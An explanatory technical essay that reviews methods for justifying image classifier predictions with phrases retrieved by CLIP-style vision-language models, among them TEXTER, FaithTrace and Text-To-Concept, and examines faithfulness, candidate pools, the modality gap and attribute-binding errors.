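# Explaining image classifier decisions with text retrieved by vision-language models

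## What it means to justify a classifier's decision with retrieved text

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as cat, volcano or western grebe. It outputs the category and some numbers, but no reason. One family of methods supplies a reason afterwards by retrieving text. These methods use a model trained jointly on images and text to score a large set of short statements, such as "pink plumage" or "glass aquarium", and report the statements that score best. The full set is called the candidate pool. Text offered in support of a prediction is called a justification. It may not describe what caused the prediction, and most of the difficulty in the subject comes from that possibility.

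### The classifier and the heatmap

An image classifier usually has two parts. The encoder f turns the image x into a feature vector z = f(x), a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. The classification head g turns z into class logits g(z), one raw score per category, and the category with the highest logit is the prediction. The head is usually linear. It has a weight vector w_c for each category c, and the logit of c is the dot product w_c · z, often plus a constant. Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) point out in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* that these weights are the same for every image. A particular image can therefore affect the decision only through z.

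With a linear head, a logit is a sum over feature coordinates, so we can calculate exactly how much each coordinate contributed. But the coordinates have no names, so knowing that the 1,207th was large explains little, and the sum doesn't show which property of the image made it large.

For years, the common way to explain an image classifier's decision was a heatmap marking the regions of the picture that mattered for the prediction. *Grad-CAM* (2016), one of the best-known methods, follows the gradients of a class logit back to the encoder's last convolutional layer, which still keeps a rough layout of the picture, and uses them to build a coarse map of the important regions. Such a map doesn't show what the classifier detected in those regions. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heatmaps for bird photographs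 usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so a reader still has to guess whether colour, texture or the shape of some part determined the prediction. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives a starker example, a photograph of a dog whose evidence maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

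In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), online workers looked at images with their heatmaps and judged which of two concepts had mattered more to the classifier. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The study used only 60 images from three object classes. Heatmaps did help untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one in the human studies in *Grad-CAM*, but text that justifies a decision would have to identify which of two properties mattered more.

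### Generators that learned from human reasons

The first deep-learning attempts to justify a classifier's decision trained a second network to write the reason. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a sentence generator for a classifier of 200 North American bird species. The generator receives the classifier's image features and predicted species, and is trained with two signals. The first rewards it for reproducing, word by word, sentences that people had written about the picture. The second rewards it more when a separate text classifier, given only the generated sentence, assigns a higher probability to the true species. Mentioning a "red eye" in a sentence about a western grebe therefore increases the reward, because it helps distinguish the grebe from a Laysan albatross, whether or not the bird classifier used the eye in its decision.

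Hendricks and colleagues distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model arrived at its output (their example cites a filter with a high activation), from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence is compatible with the output. They chose the second kind because it may serve non-experts better. They also stressed that the bird sentences in their training data were descriptions and had not been written to explain a classification.

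In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected reasons written by people. For 18,030 photographs of 397 activities, annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..", with the true activity filled in. A second dataset covers questions about images, such as whether a meal is healthy. The model trained on these sentences points to a region of the image and writes a reason. The researchers scored its reasons by their similarity to the human ones and also had human judges compare the two. The judges saw only cases in which the model had predicted correctly.

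*NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022) starts from a weakness in pipelines that use one model to answer and another to explain. Because the two models are independent, the explanation is cut off from the reasoning behind the answer. *NLX-GPT* instead uses a single language model to write the answer and the explanation as one stream of text. This ties the two together, but it does not show that the explanation reports the causes of the answer, since the model still learns to explain from human-written explanations. This remedy is also unavailable for a classifier that already exists. Sammani and colleagues note that their model can explain an outside model's answer if a user appends that answer to the input, but the answer is then all it receives from the outside model.

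Sammani and Deligiannis, who co-wrote *NLX-GPT*, now object to training explanation generators on annotated reasons. They argue that such generators express what the annotators want and are therefore unfaithful to the model. Their argument seems right to me about the training target, because the annotators of the activity photographs worked from a picture and its true label without seeing a classifier.

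If one classifier labels a picture "mountain biking" because of the path and another does so because of the helmet, a generator would be given the same sentence to imitate for both. In *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023) warn that in medical imaging, heavy supervision with human text may hide the shortcuts an auditor wants to find, because people do not write down cues they do not use themselves.

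The objection applies to training an explainer on human-written reasons, but not to training in general. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) trains an explainer by interchange intervention, which copies internal activations from the run on one input into the run on another and checks that the explainer follows the change. Retrieval avoids the objection differently, by not using human-written reasons at all. An explanation produced without such reasons, and without retraining the classifier, is called a zero-shot explanation.

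### CLIP and retrieval by cosine similarity

Retrieval needs some way to compare a picture with a phrase, and a vision-language model (VLM) provides it. The usual choice is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each ends in a linear map into the same vector space, so that a photograph and a phrase both become vectors of equal length, and one can measure the angle between them. The measure is cosine similarity:

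cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A statement's matching score is the cosine between its vector and the image's vector. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Training makes these angles meaningful. Radford and colleagues fed CLIP batches of 32,768 image-text pairs and computed the cosine of every image with every text in the batch, about a billion combinations. The loss raises the cosines of the 32,768 real pairs and lowers the others, training the model both to pick the right text for each image and to pick the right image for each text. Radford and colleagues had first tried to make a model predict the exact words of each caption. They switched to matching images with whole texts because this easier task taught the model to recognise categories far more efficiently.

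Retrieval then takes little work. The text encoder turns every statement in the candidate pool into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and a program sorts the statements by cosine and returns the first few. (CLIP classifies pictures in the same way, with category names in place of statements.)

The score is sometimes wrong, but even a perfect score would only measure how well a phrase matches an image, because that is what the training rewarded. The training involved no other classifier, so a high score for "whiskers" means that whiskers match this image, whether or not the classifier under study used them.

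### Cushions and whisker spots

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) illustrates the problem with a photograph that a classifier labels "cat".

1. The classifier's encoder computes z = f(x), and the head gives "cat" the highest logit.
2. An aligner, a small learned map, carries z over into CLIP's image space. The classifier has learned from images alone, and its feature vector could not otherwise meet a text vector.
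3. CLIP's text encoder embeds the candidate pool, in their standard set-up 130 phrases of one to three words.
4. A program computes the 130 cosines and sorts the phrases.

Text-To-Concept, an earlier method that works this way from the features of the whole image, returns "cushions". TEXTER, by Yamauchi and colleagues, instead uses the feature vector of a synthetic image in step 2. This image is built to activate the neurons that contributed most to the "cat" logit, and TEXTER returns "whisker spots".

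The illustration gives one phrase per method, while the examples with several objects in a picture give three. In those examples, for the prediction "person", whole-image matching returns "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER returns "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression". The car phrases were probably available because this experiment pools the phrases for all the categories that the classifier predicted for the picture. This is hard for whole-image matching, which has no information about which prediction it is supposed to explain.

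Most readers will at first find "whisker spots" the better answer because it is one a person would give. Yamauchi and colleagues call the cushions dominant but irrelevant, yet a classifier could well have learned to associate cats with cushions. In that case, "cushions" would be the more accurate explanation and the more useful one for anyone repairing the classifier.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

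Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, take two standards for explanations from earlier work, plausibility and faithfulness, and insist on distinguishing them because many researchers conflate them. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, which for a classifier means what actually drove its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, they note that training a generator on human-written explanations favors plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness.

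They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes that the reason is the model's own. Rudin shows how such a reason could arise without any obvious error. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model that uses race might imitate the first quite accurately and produce the explanation that the person will be arrested "because they are black", although the first model never used race. The same mistake can happen with bird pictures. If western grebes have red eyes, the explanation "it has red eyes" will fit the grebes that the classifier recognises, including those it recognised by the neck or the water.

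Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the definitions that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, a rule that many evaluations break. People who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. On this view, the human ratings of Sammani and colleagues' explanations measured plausibility. Raters gave those explanations 83.2 points on the image-question dataset, against 71.5 for the best earlier system.

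Explanations can also help people work better without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as a claim about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also want tests to cover wrong predictions as much as right ones, so explanations can't be judged against the true label.

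A faithful reason would be most useful when a classifier is wrong. Sammani and Deligiannis show an image of a leatherback turtle that a classifier labelled a volcano. Heatmaps indicate at most that the main object mattered. The sentence from their zero-shot method mentions a bright red glow, and they conclude that the classifier is not robust to shifts in colour. That conclusion depends on the sentence being faithful, but one can test it by changing the colour and running the classifier again.

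Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation method to be completely faithful to the model, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information. They propose judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. This allowance matters especially for retrieved text, since three short phrases cannot reproduce a sum over hundreds or thousands of coordinates. It is more sensible to ask how much of the decision the phrases capture.

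### Asking a large vision-language model instead

Yamauchi and colleagues decided against using VLMs that write free text, because such models are meant for general visual understanding and do not explain the decisions of a specific classifier. If a current model of this kind were shown the turtle, told that a classifier answered "volcano", and asked why, it would quite likely mention the red glow. The objection would still apply, however capable the VLM becomes.

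The VLM receives the picture and the word "volcano", but not the classifier's weights, its feature vector or its behaviour on other pictures. Two classifiers might both answer "volcano", one because of the red light and the other because of a watermark that was common on volcano photographs in its training data. The VLM receives the same input in both cases, so apart from random variation it gives the same answer, and no single reason it names can be right for both. It may guess well, since classifiers often rely on conspicuous features, but it has no access to the classifier's workings to correct a wrong guess. Ranking statements by CLIP's score for the raw image has the same defect.

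A method therefore needs some access to the classifier, whether to z, to the weights and gradients, or at least to its outputs on altered pictures. Access alone is not enough. In the cat example, Text-To-Concept started from the classifier's own z and still returned "cushions", because z contains a lot of information about the picture that hardly affects the "cat" logit. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) extends this objection to TEXTER, which isolates the features behind the decision but still picks its phrases by similarity in CLIP's space. The paper instead proposes using the VLM only to connect text with vision, and testing each statement by its influence, which is how much the class logit changes when z moves in the direction that corresponds to the statement.

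## The candidate statements and the score that ranks them

A retrieval method can report only reasons that are in its candidate pool. FaithTrace, the influence-based method from *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, selects phrases by a different rule from TEXTER, but both methods build their pools the same way and use CLIP to match phrases with images. Omissions from the pool and errors in CLIP's matching therefore affect both.

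### Where the statements come from

The simplest pool of candidate statements is a fixed vocabulary, such as the thousand most common words in a collection of captions. Using the same list for every picture and classifier makes results easy to compare, but a general vocabulary contains few of the terms that distinguish one bird species from another. Phrases taken from captions are more specific, but they miss the same things that human-written reasons miss.

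Many newer methods ask a language model to list features for each class, and some also ask a VLM that can write text to describe the particular picture. Yamauchi and colleagues do both:

1. GPT-3.5-turbo receives the name of the predicted class and lists features that would distinguish it in a photo. It writes about ten phrases per request, and each request repeats the phrases written so far so that the model can avoid them. This source supplies 100 phrases.
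2. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM that writes text, receives the picture along with the class name and lists features visible in this picture that help distinguish it as that class. This source supplies 30 phrases.
3. A program removes duplicates.

Both prompts ask for phrases of one to three words that describe parts of the object or its surroundings. The example in the GPT-3.5 prompt, for a lemur, includes "long tail" and "gray fur" but also "branches" and "forest". Including surroundings helps users find a classifier's flaws, because classifiers often learn to rely on backgrounds, and a pool of only body parts could not reveal that.

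The prompts also forbid the class name. Without this rule, "cat" would probably match most pictures of cats better than any other phrase, and it would explain nothing. The rule still allows near-repetitions. For the prediction "TV monitor", TEXTER's three phrases included "tv stand" and "flat screen".

Most of these experiments use ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so the class-level lists total 100,000 phrases. These can be generated once and stored, but the image-level phrases require new calls to the VLM for every picture and every label.

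Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot retrieve a concept missing from the pool. The imagined classifier that recognises volcanoes by a watermark is an example. A language model's list of volcano features won't include watermarks, and a VLM prompted to describe what distinguishes the picture as a volcano probably won't mention them either. The method then returns the highest-scoring of 130 wrong phrases, and its output looks the same as when the right phrase is available.

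The FaithTrace experiments give a rough idea of how often the pool lacks the main cause of a decision. FaithTrace ranks phrases by influence, so if its top phrase has a negative influence, every other phrase in the pool does too. This happened for 0.7% to 4.2% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, depending on the classifier, and the paper attributes it to the finite pool. I would treat these figures as a minimum, because a pool that lacks the main cause will usually still contain some phrase with a small positive influence, and those cases are not counted.

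A pool built from these prompts is also unlikely to contain statements about absent features, such as "no crest". The prompts ask for features that help to tell that something is in the photo, and all their examples name things that are present. But a classifier may prefer one of two similar bird species partly because the bird in the picture lacks the other's crest.

### A pool written for the predicted label

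Both prompts include the predicted class, even when it is wrong. In that case, GPT-3.5 lists features of the wrong class and Qwen2.5-VL is asked what in the picture supports it, so nearly every statement in the pool is a reason for the wrong label.

The FaithTrace paper shows a jay that a classifier labelled a little blue heron. Earlier methods return "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which would fit many bird pictures, while FaithTrace returns "wetland habitat". Most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands, and the paper concludes that the classifier relied on the background. That may well be right, but language models readily associate herons with wetlands, so the phrase would probably have been among the candidates whatever the classifier had used. The classifier may instead have relied on the blue plumage that the two species share. Testing it on the same jay against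 a different background would help to decide between these explanations.

The paper also tests FaithTrace on 100 misclassified pictures for each of five classifiers. The top-ranked phrase had a positive influence on the wrong label in every picture for four of the classifiers and in 99 of 100 for the fifth. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the highest-scoring of 130 phrases, nearly all written to support one label, will almost always raise that label's logit.

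A pool of this kind also makes any selection sound sensible. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Yamauchi and colleagues compared three random phrases from the pool with the three that Text-To-Concept ranked highest. Depending on the classifier, CLIP's average similarity between phrases and picture was 0.304 to 0.308 for the random phrases and 0.314 to 0.318 for the top-ranked ones. They put the phrases in a sentence that also names the class, which probably hides part of the difference. Even so, much of such an explanation's fit to the picture seems to come from the pool and the class name, before any ranking.

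One partial remedy is to merge the pools of several classes. Yamauchi and colleagues did this for an image of a water snake that a classifier had labeled a stick insect. To explain "stick insect", TEXTER selected phrases such as "slender antennae" and "slender body segments" from the merged pool. For "water snake", it selected "slithering through vegetation" and "venomous look". They infer that the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for insect limbs.

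The merged pool makes this result more informative, because TEXTER could have returned snake phrases for "stick insect" and did not. But the researchers knew which second class to add. For a picture without a known label, a user would have to merge the pools of the classifier's few highest-scoring classes, and the right class might not be among them. The merged pool would still have no phrase for a watermark, because no class's list includes one.

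### What contrastive training rewards

CLIP's matching score has a peculiar scale, which follows from the way the model learned. For a batch of N image-text pairs, write a_ij for the cosine between image i and text j. As Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, set it out, training tries to raise the probability

P_i = exp(a_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(a_ij / τ)

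for every image i. This is the probability of picking the right text for image i out of all N texts in the batch. The loss is the average of −log P_i, combined with the same quantity for picking the right image for each text. The number τ, called the temperature, determines how much small differences between cosines count. CLIP adjusts its own temperature during training, starting at 0.07 and ending at 0.01.

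Adding the same amount to every cosine for image i multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so P_i doesn't change. Only the differences between cosines matter, and at a temperature of 0.01, small differences are enough to bring P_i close to 1. Suppose the right text has a cosine of 0.3 with the image and each of the other 32,767 texts in a CLIP batch has a cosine of 0.1. Dividing the difference of 0.2 by the temperature gives an exponent of 20, and P_i is about 0.9999. Further training on this image would change the model very little, even though a cosine of 0.3 looks like a poor match to anyone who expects good matches to be close to 1.

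This explains why the scores of random and top-ranked phrases are so close together. At CLIP's final temperature, a difference of only 0.01 changes the odds between two texts by a factor of about 2.7. Because the training sets no fixed point on the scale, we can't tell from a score alone whether a phrase is true of the picture. Yamauchi and colleagues reasonably suggest that uniformly low similarities may be a sign that the pool lacks the right statements, but a user would have to work out from many other pictures what counts as low.

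The training task also compares whole texts. The model can often pick the right caption for a photograph of a horse from a random batch of web captions just by recognising that the picture shows a horse, since few of the other captions will be about horses. Getting the horse's colour right helps only when another caption in the batch mentions a horse of a different colour. The loss therefore does little to make the model check every word.

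### Images and texts in separate regions

*Mind the Gap* (2022) found that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy completely separate regions of their shared space, and named this the modality gap. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) describes a common measure of the gap, which is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector after scaling all vectors to length 1.

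Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the gap. According to *Mind the Gap*, each encoder confines its vectors to a narrow cone even before training, the two cones start out apart, and contrastive training preserves the distance between them. *Two Effects, One Trigger* disputes this because a gap also emerged in models that started without one. Fahim and Murphy's *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) found that a gap forms even when both encoders receive the same kind of data, and attributes it to the contrastive loss.

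Mager and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They gave two small image encoders identical starting weights and trained them to match two distorted versions of each digit, so neither the type of data nor the starting weights could cause a gap. At a temperature of 0.01, the two encoders' vectors still separated almost immediately.

Their explanation is that every wrong pair in the loss combines an output of one encoder with an output of the other, so the model can lower the cosines of these pairs by moving one whole set of outputs away from the other. This can't be the full explanation, since lowering every cosine by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. But it also means the loss doesn't penalize a gap once one has formed, and the digit experiment is good evidence that low temperatures create one.

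Part of the gap between image and text embeddings doesn't affect the retrieval ranking. The statements are all text, so any distance from the image that they have in common lowers all their scores together without changing their order.

A different effect does change the order. Write m for the average image vector and u = m + u′ for the vector of one picture. If t is the vector of a statement, and all vectors have length 1 before averaging, the matching score is

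u · t = m · t + u′ · t

Only u′ · t depends on what distinguishes this picture from others. The term m · t is the statement's average score over all pictures, and it raises the scores of statements that lie close to the average picture. If the image vectors occupy a narrow cone, m is long and this increase can be large.

This might be one reason why matching by similarity so often returns generic phrases, though the FaithTrace paper doesn't test it. In that paper, both Text-To-Concept and TEXTER explain a magpie with "foraging behavior", which also turned up for the jay. A user could remove the advantage some statements start with by subtracting each statement's average score over a large collection of pictures.

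However, shifting the averages together does not remove the whole gap. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that the difference between the averages accounts for most of the gap, and that part of the rest comes from information specific to images or to texts.

It is also unclear how much a smaller gap helps. *Mind the Gap* found that widening it could improve performance on several tasks. In *Fill the Gap*, Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025) consider the gap harmful to retrieval and classification by text, and report benefits from reducing it. Mager and colleagues changed the loss so that the wrong pairs also include image-image and text-text pairs. A gap then increases the loss, because two unrelated images on the same side of it would have a higher cosine similarity than an image and its own caption.

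When they fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs with this loss, the gap shrank, retrieval stayed about as good, and classification from class names improved on all four of their image benchmarks. Raising the temperature or adding loss terms like those Fahim and Murphy propose did not bring that improvement, so closing the gap is not enough by itself. These experiments also measure whether the right caption or class name comes first, not whether a short phrase is true of the picture.

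### High scores for things a photograph cannot show

For a picture of an American bullfrog, Text-To-Concept returned "distinctive ribbit sound". GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-VL had written this phrase for the candidate pool, even though both prompts ask for visual features. CLIP's similarity score also contributed to the error by ranking the phrase first out of about 130.

In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) investigated this tendency by training a small language model, Mistral-7B, to write descriptions that a VLM scores highly. They asked it 25 questions about each class, such as how a photo of a lenten rose looks, and then trained it by reinforcement learning. The reward was the average cosine similarity between a description and pictures of its class, minus a penalty for straying too far from the original language model. The penalty kept the text readable. Finally, they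 used ChatGPT to sort the descriptions by whether they added information about the class and, if so, whether that information concerned appearance.

The researchers repeated this for seven VLMs and six datasets of flowers, pets, birds, dogs, aircraft and cars. In 33 of the 42 combinations, the VLM classified pictures more accurately with the new descriptions than with 80 generic templates such as "a photo of a ...". The analysis covers only those 33. In 26 of them, much or nearly all of the improvement came from descriptions with no information about the class, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the class name.

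The informative descriptions improved accuracy by themselves in 19 combinations. In 15 of these, information unrelated to appearance, such as a bird being North American, contributed substantially.

The results for CLIP also show how much the pattern depends on the subject. Each figure is the percentage of pictures that CLIP classified correctly with one group of descriptions:

| Descriptions | Flowers | Birds |
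|---|---|---|
| Generic templates | 63.3 | 51.5 |
| No information about the class | 72.2 | 46.5 |
| Information about appearance | 66.9 | 53.4 |
| Other information only | 73.5 | 50.4 |

For flowers, CLIP did far better with facts about origin or botanical family than with descriptions of the flower. For birds, only the group describing appearance beat the templates.

The finding about empty descriptions applies to retrieval only in part, because those descriptions contain the class name, which probably accounts for most of their effect, and the pools for TEXTER and FaithTrace exclude it. The finding about invisible facts is more worrying. Web pages about bullfrogs mention their call, and contrastive training rewards any wording that tends to accompany a kind of picture, so it is unsurprising that "ribbit" matches a bullfrog. The phrase is true of bullfrogs, but an image classifier cannot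 have used sound to make its decision.

The method uses reinforcement learning, which can be unstable, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting individual descriptions. ChatGPT agreed with the researchers on whether a description was informative in 86% of 2,100 cases, and on whether it described appearance in 88%. Those error rates are tolerable for results as large as CLIP's on flowers, but many of the other differences are only a point or two of accuracy.

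The preferred descriptions of better classifiers were not more visual. With generic templates, DFN was the most accurate of the seven VLMs on all six datasets. It improved on only two of them, where only 0.3% and 23% of its preferred descriptions contained any information. Adding "Click to enlarge" to a template raised SigLIP's accuracy on dogs from 77.2% to 78.2% but made no real difference for CLIP.

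The descriptions trained for different VLMs also differed. For flowers, CLIP's descriptions focused more on family and size, and those for ALIGN, another VLM, focused more on parts and colour. CLIP's accuracy on flowers fell from 73.7% to 69.8% when it used the descriptions trained for ALIGN. Replacing the VLM in a retrieval method might therefore change the top phrases even if the classifier stayed the same.

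### White horses, word order and negation

A phrase can also name visible things and still be false. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Grad-ECLIP* how CLIP scores such phrases on 60 photographs of everyday scenes. For each photograph they chose a base word that fits, such as "horse", a second word that fits, such as "young", and one that doesn't, such as "white". They compared the score of "white horse" with the scores of "horse" and "white".

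The false phrases usually scored only slightly below the base word and well above the false word alone. A false word's own score explained 11% of the variation in the scores of phrases that contained it, compared with 61% for words that fit. Most of the true phrases scored higher than the base word. A correct adjective thus tends to raise a phrase's CLIP score, while a wrong one lowers it only a little. In a ranked list, a false phrase such as "white horse" may come below "young horse" but above a true phrase about something small in the background.

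Zhao and colleagues also made heat maps showing which regions of a picture contribute to the score of a word or phrase. Adding the maps for "young" and "horse" gave almost exactly the map for "young horse", and the same was true of the false phrases, with average similarities between 0.95 and 0.98. Multiplying the maps, which keeps only regions that fit both words, gave similarities between 0.54 and 0.79. This suggests that CLIP treats a phrase largely as a sum of its words. "White horse" could then match a picture of a brown horse beside a white fence, because the fence fits "white" and the horse fits "horse". Researchers call attaching a property to the wrong object an error of attribute binding.

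A sum would also ignore word order, so "bird eating fish" and "fish eating bird" would get the same score. Real VLMs are not pure sums, but Esfandiarpoor and colleagues cite work going back to 2020 on how sensitive VLMs are to word order. They also name poor handling of combined concepts as the most studied VLM weakness. Phrases of one to three words leave less room for such errors than full sentences.

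Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each of the 1,000 most common words in a set of captions contributes to CLIP's score, and compared this with human ratings of how concrete the words are. Concrete words contributed more, and word frequency did not seem to account for this. Zhao and colleagues did not test negation, but "no" and "without" are very abstract, so the results suggest that CLIP may give them little weight. If it does, and it adds up the contributions of the other words, "no whiskers" will score nearly as high as "whiskers" on a picture of a cat with whiskers. Adding negated phrases to the pool would therefore be a poor way to cover absences, at least with CLIP's score.

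A phrase about colour, such as "pink plumage", is a safer result than one about size, such as "small beak", and phrases about position are close to useless. On 50 computer-generated scenes of simple solids, Zhao and colleagues compared CLIP's heat map for an attribute with the outlines of the objects that have it. The average similarity was 0.67 for colour, 0.60 for shape, 0.58 for material, 0.46 for size and 0.28 for location. Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change the similarity.

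Both sets of pictures are small, and heat maps are only approximate explanations of CLIP. The experiments also test a model from 2021, so they should not count as evidence about the large VLMs of 2026. But they are directly relevant to TEXTER and FaithTrace, which still use CLIP to connect phrases with pictures.

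## Connecting an image-only classifier to text

An ordinary image classifier has no text encoder, so a learned map has to connect it to phrases. ResNet-50, for example, is a widely used convolutional network that turns a picture into a vector z of 2,048 numbers. Researchers have mapped z into CLIP's space, where every phrase already has a vector, and have also mapped phrases into the classifier's own space, which already contains a weight vector for each class.

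### Predicting CLIP's image vector

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, took the first route:

1. Run each training picture x through the classifier's encoder to get z, and through CLIP's image encoder to get E(x).
2. Fit an affine map h(z) = Wz + b, which is a matrix followed by a shift, so that h(z) predicts E(x). The fit is by least squares, so it minimises the average of ‖Wz + b − E(x)‖² over the pictures.
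3. Put each phrase into several templates, such as "a bad photo of the ...", embed them with CLIP's text encoder and average the vectors.
4. For a new picture, rank the phrases by their cosine with h(z).

Neither the classifier nor CLIP changes, and fitting the map between their features requires no labels or captions. Moayeri and colleagues used the ImageNet-1K training set, but a random fifth of its images, or the images from about a third of its classes, was roughly enough. They kept the map affine because a more flexible one might alter the meaning of the features.

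They measured the fit with R² and retained accuracy. R², the share of the variation in the target vectors that the map predicts, exceeded 0.6 for many pairs of models. Retained accuracy is the accuracy of the target model's own head on the mapped vectors, divided by the target model's normal accuracy. It was high for maps from ImageNet models into CLIP's space and lower for maps out of it. They attribute the difference mainly to CLIP's shorter vectors. Some vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, were even more accurate through other models' heads than those models were themselves. Retained accuracy therefore depends heavily on how well the original features separate the classes, so a high value doesn't show that h(z) closely resembles the target.

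Yamauchi and colleagues used the aligner for TEXTER, with released weights where these existed, and *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* fits the same map with the same loss for FaithTrace. Any distortion in the aligner therefore affects all three methods.

The fit also gives each phrase a direction in the classifier's space. Least squares sends the average feature vector z̄ to the average CLIP image vector m, so h(z) = m + W(z − z̄). For a phrase with vector t,

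h(z) · t = m · t + (z − z̄) · Wᵀt

The cosine divides by the length of h(z), which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every phrase. The ranking depends on how far z lies along the direction Wᵀt, plus the constant m · t, which already favours generic phrases in CLIP's own ranking. The constant matters more here because least-squares predictions vary less than their targets. At an R² of 0.6, the part that depends on the picture shrinks to about three quarters of its usual size (√0.6 ≈ 0.77), while m stays the same. This may contribute to generic answers such as "bird in motion".

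### What the aligned features can recognise

Moayeri and colleagues tested the aligner by classifying pictures as CLIP does, choosing the class name whose embedding is closest to h(z), without further training. On a task with 17 broad categories of ImageNet pictures, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing.

Most models barely beat guessing on digits. The researchers suggest that the models may not represent what distinguishes digits, since this would hardly help with ImageNet. Most of the models beat CLIP on colours, even though CLIP's text encoder supplied the vectors for the colour names. But that test had only one plain patch for each of 11 colours, so each patch accounted for nine percentage points of accuracy.

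A more relevant test used RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet pictures in ten classes that people had labelled for 28 attributes. Moayeri and colleagues scored each attribute by its cosine similarity with the aligned features of a ResNet-50. The scores reached an AUROC of 0.8, which means a picture with the attribute outscored a picture without it about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUROC was at least 0.75 for 72% of the attributes.

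Parts of objects did best and colours worst, which is a reason to be cautious about phrases such as "pink plumage". CLIP's heat maps located colour better than other properties, and the aligned models named the colours of plain patches well, but recognising the colour of an object in a photograph is evidently harder.

The researchers then trained a linear layer to predict the class from the 28 cosines alone. It was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier that received the true attribute labels. This small difference is weak evidence that the cosines measure the attributes they are named after, because the linear layer uses only the numbers. Swapping the names "wings" and "wheels" would not change its accuracy. The AUROC measures how well the names match what is in the picture, but not whether the classifier used those attributes.

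### Whether the aligner describes CLIP or the classifier

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to explaining a classifier through CLIP because users then have to interpret the classifier through CLIP's notion of similarity instead of the classifier's own representation, and because the explanation may import CLIP's biases. They also criticize Text-To-Concept for discarding the classifier's distribution over classes.

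This last complaint is correct. The fit uses z and CLIP's image vectors but never the classification head. Two classifiers that share an encoder and differ only in their heads therefore get the same aligner and, given the same pool of phrases, the same ranking, even if one head relies on the water and the other on the bird.

A better fit makes the matching more reliable, but it also limits how much the explanation can depend on the classifier. With an R² of 1, h(z) would equal CLIP's own image vector, and the ranking would be the one CLIP gives for the raw image. Every perfectly aligned classifier would then receive the same explanation for a given image.

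Moayeri and colleagues defend the aligner by arguing that, as a simple affine map, it "minimally changes the content" of the classifier's representation. The argument has some merit, because the aligner computes h(z) from z alone, so h(z) cannot contain any detail of the picture that z lacks. The digit results also fit this argument, since the classifiers stayed close to chance accuracy even where CLIP did somewhat better.

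It also weakens one of Sammani and colleagues' examples. They worry that CLIP's typographic bias, its tendency to identify an object by the words written on it, could carry over to another model. With an affine aligner, the bias can carry over only to the extent that z records the writing. An ImageNet classifier that can hardly tell digits apart probably records little of it.

But the defence doesn't rule out omissions. Suppose a classifier has only two features: a, which is 1 if the picture has a watermark and 0 otherwise, and r, the strength of a red glow. Its volcano logit is 3a + r. If CLIP's vector encodes the glow but not the watermark, the best prediction of that vector uses only r. R² is then 1, yet adding the watermark raises the logit by 3 and leaves the score of every phrase unchanged.

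The aligner inevitably discards some of a ResNet-50's information, because it maps 2,048 numbers to the 512 of the CLIP model that Moayeri and colleagues used. As a result, z can move in at least 1,536 independent directions without changing h(z). The classification head can still use those directions, and its weights may lie partly along them. Since W and w_c are both known, one could measure this for any class by computing how much of w_c the aligner discards.

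The affine map can also replace one property with another that usually accompanies it. Suppose z records open water but nothing about feet. Water often appears with ducks in the training pictures, so least squares will use water to predict the part of CLIP's vector that relates to ducks. A picture of an empty lake may then score well for "webbed feet", even though the map has added no information to z.

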